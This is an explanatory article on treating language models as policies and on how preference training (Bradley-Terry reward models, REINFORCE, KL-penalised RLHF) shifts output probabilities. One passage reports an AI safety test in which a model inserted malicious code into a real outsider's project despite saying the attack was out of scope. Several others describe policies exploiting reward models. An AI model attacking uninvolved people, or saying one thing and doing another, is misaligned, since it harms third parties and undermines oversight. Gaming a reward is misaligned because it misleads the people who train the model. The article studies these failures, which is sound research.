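# Language models as policies, and how preference training changes the probabilities of their outputs

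## What it means to call a language model a policy

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Developers first train a model to predict existing text. Most then train it further on human judgements. A person picks the better of two answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model in a way that should make similar answers more likely.

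Much of the mathematics and vocabulary for this second stage comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers who train language models on preferences therefore call the model the policy and the pieces of text it produces its actions. This usage is exact, although in ordinary English a policy is usually a document.

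### From scores to text

A token is a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a long word, a punctuation mark or a special marker that ends the output. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes this layer as a linear projection from the model's internal representation onto the vocabulary.

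A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax formula does the conversion. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

A vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", might have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If training raises the logit of "maybe" from 0 to 1 and leaves the other two alone, the probabilities become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Because probabilities must sum to 1, raising the probability of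 one token lowers the total probability of the others. "Yes" therefore loses almost nine percentage points even though its logit is unchanged, while the ratio of its probability to that of "no" is still 2.718.

A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. Many systems first adjust the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the original three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the program picks the most likely token more often. As the temperature approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1. One network can therefore behave as several policies, depending on the sampling settings. When researchers quote a probability for "the model", they usually mean the one at temperature 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

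The probability of a whole output follows from the token probabilities by multiplication. Suppose a prompt asks whether a shop opens on Sundays. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. With "Yes" in place, it gives a full stop 0.4, and with "Yes." in place it gives the end marker 0.9. The complete output "Yes." then has probability

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18

Each factor is conditional on everything before it. The 0.4 is the probability of a full stop after this prompt and the first word "Yes", and it could be quite different after "No". The product also includes the probability of the end marker, because without it the result would be 0.20, the total probability of all outputs that begin "Yes.", including those that go on to list the opening hours.

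Products like this shrink very fast. An output of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion, even though each token was very likely. Researchers therefore work with the log probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns multiplication into addition. For the three tokens above, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.916 and −0.105, which add up to about −1.71, the logarithm of 0.18. A log probability of zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely outputs. Adding 0.693 to any log probability doubles the probability. Each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long outputs tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

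The first stage of training works on the same quantity. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the summed log probability of the tokens that came next in existing text (see *Definitions*). This stage uses no reward and no judgments about which of two outputs is better.

### The text so far as state, the next token as action

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. A policy maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. A policy can be a lookup table, a long computation, or anything else that determines how the agent acts in every state.

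The standard mathematical frame for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating how promising a half-finished output is, applies this frame to language models as follows. The state consists of the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the tokens produced so far. The action is the choice of the next token, and any token in the vocabulary is available in any state. The new state is the old state with the chosen token added to the end. The process stops at the end marker or at a maximum length. The last step earns a reward, and every earlier step earns zero.

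This is an unusually tidy decision process. A robot that tries the same movement twice may get two different results, because the floor is slippery or the battery is low. When a model appends a token, the result is certain, and all the chance lies in the choice of token. (Once a model calls outside tools or waits for a person's reply, text arrives that the model did not choose, and the tidiness is gone.)

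A coarser version of the same description treats the prompt alone as the state and the entire response as a single action, after which the episode ends. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, presents both versions. Theorists call a one-step problem like this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. The player sees some context, pulls one of many arms and collects a payout. For a language model, each possible response is an arm, and *REBEL* (2024), which builds a training algorithm on this formulation, points out that the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different sequences of 100 tokens, far too many to list or try.

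The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities (the product rule), so one network defines both policies. *Definitions* therefore has two entries for "policy": a rule for choosing an action in a given state, and a probability distribution over complete responses. The choice between them affects what a reward applies to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the bandit view gives a whole response a single reward, so feedback is sparse. A low score on a 300-word answer doesn't show which words were at fault. The survey also describes a partial remedy. When a model does the scoring, its attention weights, which record how much each token contributed to its final calculation, can be used to divide the score among the tokens.

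The bandit view also makes responses look more independent than they are. If training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first token from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the conditional probabilities of later tokens unchanged, the probability of the output "Yes." rises from 0.18 to 0.216. Every other output that begins with "Yes" also becomes a fifth more likely, and outputs that begin differently become less likely overall. Real responses share openings, phrases and habits of style, and, most importantly, the same network computes their probabilities.

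### Where the word comes from

"Policy" in this sense goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in the early 1950s developed dynamic programming, a method for problems in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, first defined a policy as "a sequence of decisions", a complete plan fixed in advance. That definition does not suit a language model. The classical approach was to work out the return from every possible sequence and keep the best, but Bellman observed that this became unworkable for even a moderate number of stages.

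The next page of the same lecture proposes finding "a general prescription" that gives the decision at any stage from the current state of the system, so that later decisions don't have to be fixed in advance. *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1956), a short newsletter note, gives the example of a problem with two decisions at each of ten stages. Solving for the whole plan at once involves twenty variables, but a method that gives the best decisions for the current situation has to deal with only two at a time. Bellman wrote that such a method is just what "policy" means in the physical world.

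In one of Bellman's examples of such a prescription, an owner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or breaks down for good, with different odds in the two mines. The best policy is to send the machine to the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. This rule applies to every combination of amounts of gold left in the mines. The last chapter of Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* covers "Markovian decision processes", the framework researchers now apply to language models.

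Like Bellman's policies, a language model is a prescription rather than a plan. It computes what to do next from the text so far instead of storing finished responses, so a file of fixed size can cover 10^500 cases. The resemblance is weaker in two other respects. The mine owner's rule names one mine, and chance enters only afterwards, when the machine survives or breaks, whereas a language model makes the choice itself by chance and the consequence is certain. Bellman was also mainly interested in optimal policies, the solutions to well-posed problems. Reinforcement learning uses the word for any mapping from states to actions, good or bad, so a model trained only to predict web pages is already a policy, before anyone has rewarded it.

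### Rules that nobody wrote

Like a complete rule book, a policy covers every case, so "rule set" is a fair description of it in that one respect. Given any text within its length limit, however unusual, a language model calculates probabilities for the next token. Running it again on the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Describing a policy as a rule book becomes misleading here, because a language model has no separate rule about refunds that an editor could find and delete. It consists of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, which store something closer to dispositions, or tendencies to continue certain kinds of text in certain ways. Many of the weights that help produce an answer about refunds also help produce a sonnet, so adjusting them to change one can also change the other.

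A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, whereas a rule book either permits or forbids them. If a model gives an insulting continuation a probability of 0.001, a service that meets ten million such contexts a day should expect about ten thousand insults a day. Because softmax never returns exactly zero, training can make an output extremely rare but cannot, strictly speaking, prohibit it. Prohibiting an output requires something outside the softmax, such as a filter that blocks certain tokens or checks the finished text.

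Developers choose the data, the rewards and the training algorithm, but they don't write the policy's rules. The algorithm finds weights that perform well under those choices. A description written afterwards, such as "it declines to name a drug dose unless the user mentions being a nurse", is a hypothesis about the policy that the model's outputs can disprove.

Companies do write policies in the everyday sense, and it is easy to run the two together. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a model. A constitution, such as the one Anthropic publishes for Claude, describes in prose the character and conduct that the developer wants. Neither document is the model's policy in the sense of reinforcement learning, though either can influence it. If the developer places the text in the prompt, it becomes part of the state. If the developer uses it in training, to write example answers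 or to judge them, it leaves its mark on the weights. Either way it shifts probabilities, and how far it shifts them is a matter for measurement. (A usage policy can also do its work entirely outside the model, when the company closes an offender's account.)

A model's statement of its rules is another of its outputs, so it has no special authority as a description of its policy. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, all indicating that the target was real. The more they added,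 the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, though the gap was clear in only three when the question was simply whether the project's maintainer was real.

This is consistent with the mathematics of policies, because a direct question and a half-finished task are different states, and one set of weights can give them very different distributions. In the same experiment, when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, attacks fell from all of the samples to 3 out of 25. The written rule changed the state, which made an attack much less likely but still possible.

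### One prompt, three summaries

A small example can illustrate such changes with exact numbers. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article, and the model can produce only three outputs. Output A is accurate and short, output B is accurate but padded, and output C gets the facts wrong. The model produces A with probability 0.20, B with 0.50 and C with 0.30. The example treats each whole response as one action. A real model would spread its probability over an enormous number of different summaries, and the probability of each summary would be the product of many token probabilities.

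Someone who samples a hundred summaries from this model should expect about twenty good, concise ones (A), fifty wordy ones (B) and thirty wrong ones (C). Always taking the most likely output gives B every time, even though the weights are the same. If a judge prefers A to B, preference training will use that judgement to change the three probabilities.

To say how much a policy has changed, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and an old policy Q it is

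KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outputs of P(output) × log( P(output) / Q(output) )

The logarithm is the change in an output's log probability, positive if the output has become more likely and negative if less likely. The formula averages these changes, weighting each by the output's probability under the new policy. Suppose training moves the three probabilities to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A's probability has doubled, which contributes 0.40 × 0.693 = 0.277. B's has fallen by a fifth and contributes −0.089, and C's has fallen by a third and contributes −0.081. The total is 0.107. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

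The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the old policy supplies the weights instead, the same change comes to 0.095. Putting the new policy first is practical for language models, which have too many possible outputs to sum over, because one can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the new policy, computing the log probability of each under both policies and averaging the differences. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the divergence also accumulates token by token and can be larger for a long response than for a short one.

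KL divergence measures how large a change is, not whether it is an improvement. In the table, the first change makes the concise summary more likely. The second leaves A's probability unchanged and moves a fifth of the total probability from B to C.

| | Old policy | Log probability under old policy | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate and short | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
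| B, accurate and padded | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C, inaccurate | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from old policy | 0 | | 0.107 | 0.102 |

By this measure the second policy has stayed slightly closer to the original than the first has, and half of its summaries are wrong.

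## 1952 to 2017: from a choice between two outputs to a score and an update

Using a judge's choices between summaries to change a policy's probabilities takes two steps, which researchers in different fields worked out decades apart. Statisticians developed ways to calculate a numerical score for each item from a collection of choices, and reinforcement learning researchers later developed ways to update a policy using scores. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind combined the two steps at scale.

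### Scores behind choices

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden strength, a positive number. The chance that a judge prefers one item to another is that item's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, whose model Bradley and Terry had rediscovered independently. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related. Bradley later named food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications in his survey *Paired Comparisons*.

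People who train language models usually write the strength as the exponential of a score, which can be any number. The formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function, which is the softmax formula applied to two items. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

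We can derive the logistic curve by assuming that a judge's impression of each output is its score plus a random error, and that the judge picks the output with the higher impression. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution statisticians use for extremes such as floods, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Normally distributed errors give a rival model that dates to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly. The exact shape of the curve therefore matters less than the assumption that a single score per output is enough.

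### Fitting scores to comparisons

Nobody observes the scores. An algorithm has to find the ones that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice it minimises a loss that adds up, over all comparisons,

−log σ(score of preferred output − score of rejected output)

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 7 comparisons out of 10. If d is A's score minus B's, the log probability of those choices is 7 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d). Its slope is 7 − 10σ(d), which is A's observed wins minus its expected wins. The slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the best d is log(7/3), or about 0.847. With more items, the best fit still makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

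If A had won all ten comparisons, the slope would never reach zero and the fitted difference would grow without limit. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

Scores of 0.847 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 100.847 and 100. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that the data determine the scores only up to a constant added to all of them. When language model outputs are compared, both normally answer the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax therefore doesn't show that the poem is better.

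A table of scores has no entries for outputs that no judge has seen, and these are nearly all the outputs a language model can produce. A reward model replaces the table with a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers train it with the same loss, and it can then score new outputs, though its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the outputs in the comparisons.

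### What a single score cannot represent

For any three outputs A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero. This strongly restricts the preferences that scores can represent. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A's score is 0.847 above B's and B's is 0.847 above C's. A's score must then be 1.695 above C's, so A must beat C 84.5% of the time.

Suppose judges actually prefer A to C only 60% of the time, perhaps because the two are too different to compare easily. The ranking is still consistent, with A first and C last, but no three scores reproduce all three rates. The score differences implied by the data, taken from A to B to C and back to A, add up to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.405 = 1.289 instead of zero. The table shows the maximum-likelihood fit to these preferences.

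| | Observed rate | Best fit, equal numbers of comparisons | Best fit, ten times as many comparisons of A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 70% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| B preferred to C | 70% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 69.7% | 61.4% |

The first fit gets the order right but nearly reverses the strengths of the preferences. The second comes closer on A against C but does worse on the other two pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general rule behind these results, which is that the fitted model minimizes the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. This recovers the true probabilities for the pairs in the data if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds; otherwise, the scores depend partly on the choice of pairs to compare.

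A larger reward model would not help, since it would still assign one number to each output. Wills, Li and colleagues made this precise in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026). (Direct preference optimization applies the same logistic formula to the policy itself, without a separate reward model.) For any three outputs, they add up the log odds of preference around the triangle, as in the sum of 1.289 above, then square the result. They call the average of these squares over random triples triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

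Wills and colleagues then split a fitted model's error into three parts, which come from the limits of the network, finite data, and triangle-curl. A bigger network can make the first part arbitrarily small but doesn't change the third. To prove that some error must remain, they also assume that the true preference rates and the model's predictions both stay at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. This is error in predicting choices, and a model can have some of it and still rank every pair correctly, as the first fit in the table does.

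A developer can make the assumption true by drawing the preferred outputs from one source and, independently, the rejected outputs from another. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit a Bradley-Terry model. An output's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The drawback is that the scores describe how the two sources differ, which may not be what a human judge would care about.

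### Judges who disagree

Consistent judges can produce inconsistent pooled choices. Suppose one judge ranks the outputs A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a cycle with the same rates. Each step contributes log 2 to the sum around the triangle, for a total of 2.08. If every pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts a 50% preference rate for every pair, although none of the judges is indifferent. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can favour one output. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)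 uses a similar cycle to show that the fitted reward depends on how the dataset was sampled.

Dong and colleagues also examine what happens when a reward model distinguishes outputs more finely. A reward model converts each output into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a score from it, so outputs with the same representation get the same score. A finer representation keeps real differences between outputs that a coarse one loses, but it also exposes more cycles that no score can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, finer representations reduced the error from lost differences and increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

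It is easy to read too much into that last finding. If a finer representation keeps all the information in a coarser one, it can reproduce any scores the coarser one allowed, so the lowest achievable total error cannot go up. In the three-way cycle, for example, the best fit still gives every pair even odds after two of the outputs are merged, and its total error is exactly the same. If the measured total rises, something else must be contributing, such as imperfect fitting.

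Even without a cycle, pooling judges' choices can also rank two outputs in the opposite order from their average scores. Suppose 60% of judges score A two points above B, and 40% score B four points above A. On average, they score B 0.4 points higher. But the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 2% of the time, so A wins about 54% of all comparisons and gets the higher fitted score. Strong preferences count for too little because the probability of a choice can't exceed 100%, however large the difference in scores.

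With many comparisons from one judge, maximum likelihood would recover that judge's scores up to a shift. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain why this fails for a crowd: if the judges are anonymous and each supplies as little as one comparison, there is no way to sort them into groups and fit each group separately. They measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average a method actually achieves, in the worst case. If k is the largest gap possible in any judge's scores, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from such data approaches

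(k / 2) × (exp(k) + 1) / (exp(k) − 1)

This is 1.31 for k = 2 and 2.07 for k = 4, so a method may deliver less than half of the available satisfaction when k = 4.

A service that knows something about its users can do better by giving different groups different outputs. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes account of a user's group memberships, and prove that it meets the same bound within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on real people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that treated everyone the same. The gain depends on group members having similar tastes. They show that the bound cannot be improved if membership is unrelated to preferences.

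### From a score to an update

Suppose every output has a reward, from a reward model or another source. The policy's average reward is the sum, over all outputs, of probability times reward. Training should change the model's weights to raise this average.

The slope of the average reward with respect to a weight is the sum of each reward times the slope of that output's probability. A language model has too many possible outputs for an algorithm to compute this sum. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

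slope of average reward = sum over outputs of P(output) × reward × slope of log P(output)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling. It draws an output, receives a reward, and moves each weight in proportion to the reward times the slope of the output's log probability. This requires only the value of the reward, not an explanation of why the output earned it. A positive reward makes the sampled output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

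Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the average reward. The proof also covers episodes with many steps and one reward at the end, as when a language model writes a response. Every token then gets the same credit or blame, and Williams reported that this version was especially slow for that reason.

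For a softmax policy the slopes are simple. If the algorithm samples output i, the slope of its log probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − P(i), and with respect to the logit of any other output j it is −P(j). Averaging over all the outputs that the policy might sample gives the expected change in each logit:

change in logit of j = step size × P(j) × (reward of j − average reward)

Take the three summaries again, with probabilities of 0.20 for A (concise), 0.50 for B (padded) and 0.30 for C (inaccurate), and let their rewards be 1, 0 and −1. The average reward is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. With a step size of 1, the exact logit changes are:

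- A: 0.20 × (1 + 0.10) = 0.22
- B: 0.50 × (0 + 0.10) = 0.05
- C: 0.30 × (−1 + 0.10) = −0.27

Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities of about 0.248, 0.524 and 0.228, and the average reward rises from −0.10 to 0.02. The padded summary, B, has become more likely even though its reward is zero, because zero was above the old average. At the next step, zero is below the new average, so B's probability falls to 0.510 while A's rises to 0.312.

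An above-average reward guarantees only that an output's expected logit change is positive. The output's probability also depends on the other logits. In the first step, the exponential of B's logit grows by 5.1% and the sum of all three exponentials by only 0.4%, so B's probability rises. An output with a very small probability has a very small expected logit increase, so its probability can still fall if another logit rises much more.

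### The baseline

A real algorithm works from samples, and the update from a single sample can point in quite a different direction from the average. If the model produces A, the reward of 1 changes the three logits by 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. If it produces C, the changes are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. If it produces B, the reward is zero and nothing changes. Weighted by the probabilities of the outputs, these updates average to the exact values of 0.22, 0.05 and −0.27.

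Adding 10 to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average reward also rises by 10, but it makes individual updates much larger. If the model produces the inaccurate summary, its reward is now 9, which raises that summary's logit by 6.3. Such errors cancel only over many samples. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores, so an arbitrary constant like this is to be expected.

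Subtracting a baseline from the reward before updating fixes this problem. With the average reward as the baseline, producing C lowers its logit by 0.63 whether or not someone has added 10 to all the rewards. Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which output the algorithm has just sampled. On average, it contributes the baseline times the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

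The theory applies equally to every baseline, so Williams could not use it to derive the best one. He reported, however, that a running average of past rewards greatly sped up learning. Without a baseline, a simple policy whose rewards are all positive can settle permanently on the worse of two outputs.

### Learning from people's choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined the two halves for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write down a reward for it. While a policy acted in a simulated world, people watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. At the same time, a reward model learned from their choices, and a policy gradient algorithm descended from REINFORCE trained the policy on the reward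 model's scores.

The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores went into the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this change, the predicted chance of someone choosing the lower-scoring clip approaches zero as the score difference grows, even though people still make mistakes. With it, predictions stay between 5% and 95%. The team also trained several reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their scores, and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

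To measure success, the team used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the algorithm. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, although these results came from a single run per task. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, it did slightly better than training on that reward directly.

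Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons the policy improved substantially on most of them. On Qbert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training the standard algorithm on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars. On most games, human comparisons worked as well as automatic ones or slightly worse.

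The team then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' own time. The roughly 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

In one experiment, a reward model trained only on comparisons made at the start of training captured only part of the true reward, and the policy came to exploit what the model missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

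## 2019 to 2022: rewarding a language model while holding it near its starting point

The policy that played endless rallies in Pong exploited a gap in what its reward model had learned. A language model has far more opportunities to do this, because it can produce any sequence of tokens and its reward model has learned from a tiny fraction of them. In three studies between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI trained language models on rewards learned from human comparisons. All three studies penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point.

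### Three studies

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Two of their four tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a given style, either with a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, so the reward model's loss used a softmax over four scores instead of the Bradley-Terry formula for two. About 5,000 such choices per task were enough to train a model that beat the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description, in a test on 1,024 new excerpts with three labellers voting on each.

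The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 labels each. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. These figures overstate the quality of the summaries. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and a program that returned only the first three sentences beat it on both tasks. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

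In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put more effort into the labels than the previous team had. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version, correcting for length cut the preference rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

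In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from single tasks to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had contributed no training data showed about the same preferences, although they were hired through the same services as the roughly 40 contractors who had contributed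 it.

### The pipeline

InstructGPT's sequence of training steps became standard. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which labellers wrote good answers and the model trained on them the same way it had trained on web text. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was both the policy's starting point and the reference model.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, so the prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

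The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with the layer that produces the logits replaced by one that outputs a single number. It was trained with the logistic loss on score differences, and its scores were then shifted so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable. It predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied its training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70%.

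The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers and no human labels. This stage made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text recovered much of the lost performance without making labellers like the answers less.

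### What the penalty prevents

The quantity that all three studies maximised, leaving aside that extra pretraining term, is

average reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

averaged over prompts. Beta sets the price of divergence in units of reward. With beta at 1, an output that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference model does loses 0.693 from its reward, and an output that it has made half as likely gains 0.693.

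In a test without human labels, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue book excerpts, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The reward was the score of a classifier that judged whether a product review was positive. The policy continued every excerpt they printed with the same line, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated the policy's output 99.97% positive on average. When they added a bonus for randomness, the policy still produced gibberish, though it was more varied.

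The classifier was trained on real reviews, so its scores were largely uninformative for text that nobody would write. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the classifier can score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. In the style tasks, labellers judged only tone or description, so the team relied on the penalty to hold the policy near the reference model and keep the story coherent and on topic.

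The penalty does not correct errors in the reward. In one of Ziegler's runs, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such text, in fluent English, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the error after training had finished. Even when the reward has the right sign, a weak penalty can let the reward model's score rise while people's opinion of the outputs falls.

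### The best policy under the penalty

For any reward and any beta, one policy maximises the objective, and we can write it down exactly. Fix a prompt, and let P be the policy and Q the reference model. Writing out both averages gives

objective = sum over outputs of P(output) × [ reward − beta × log( P(output) / Q(output) ) ]

The reward equals beta times the logarithm of exp(reward / beta). Moving it inside the other logarithm gives

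objective = −beta × sum of P(output) × log( P(output) / [ Q(output) × exp(reward / beta) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

P*(output) = Q(output) × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Substituting it back turns the objective into

objective = beta × log Z − beta × KL(P ‖ P*)

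The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when P and P* are identical, so P* is the unique best policy. It gives each output a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(reward / beta), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

For the three summaries, the reference probabilities are 0.20 for A (concise), 0.50 for B (padded) and 0.30 for C (inaccurate), and the rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With beta at 1, multiplying A's probability by 2.718, B's by 1 and C's by 0.368 gives 0.544, 0.500 and 0.110. Dividing each by their sum, 1.154, gives the third row of the table.

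| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
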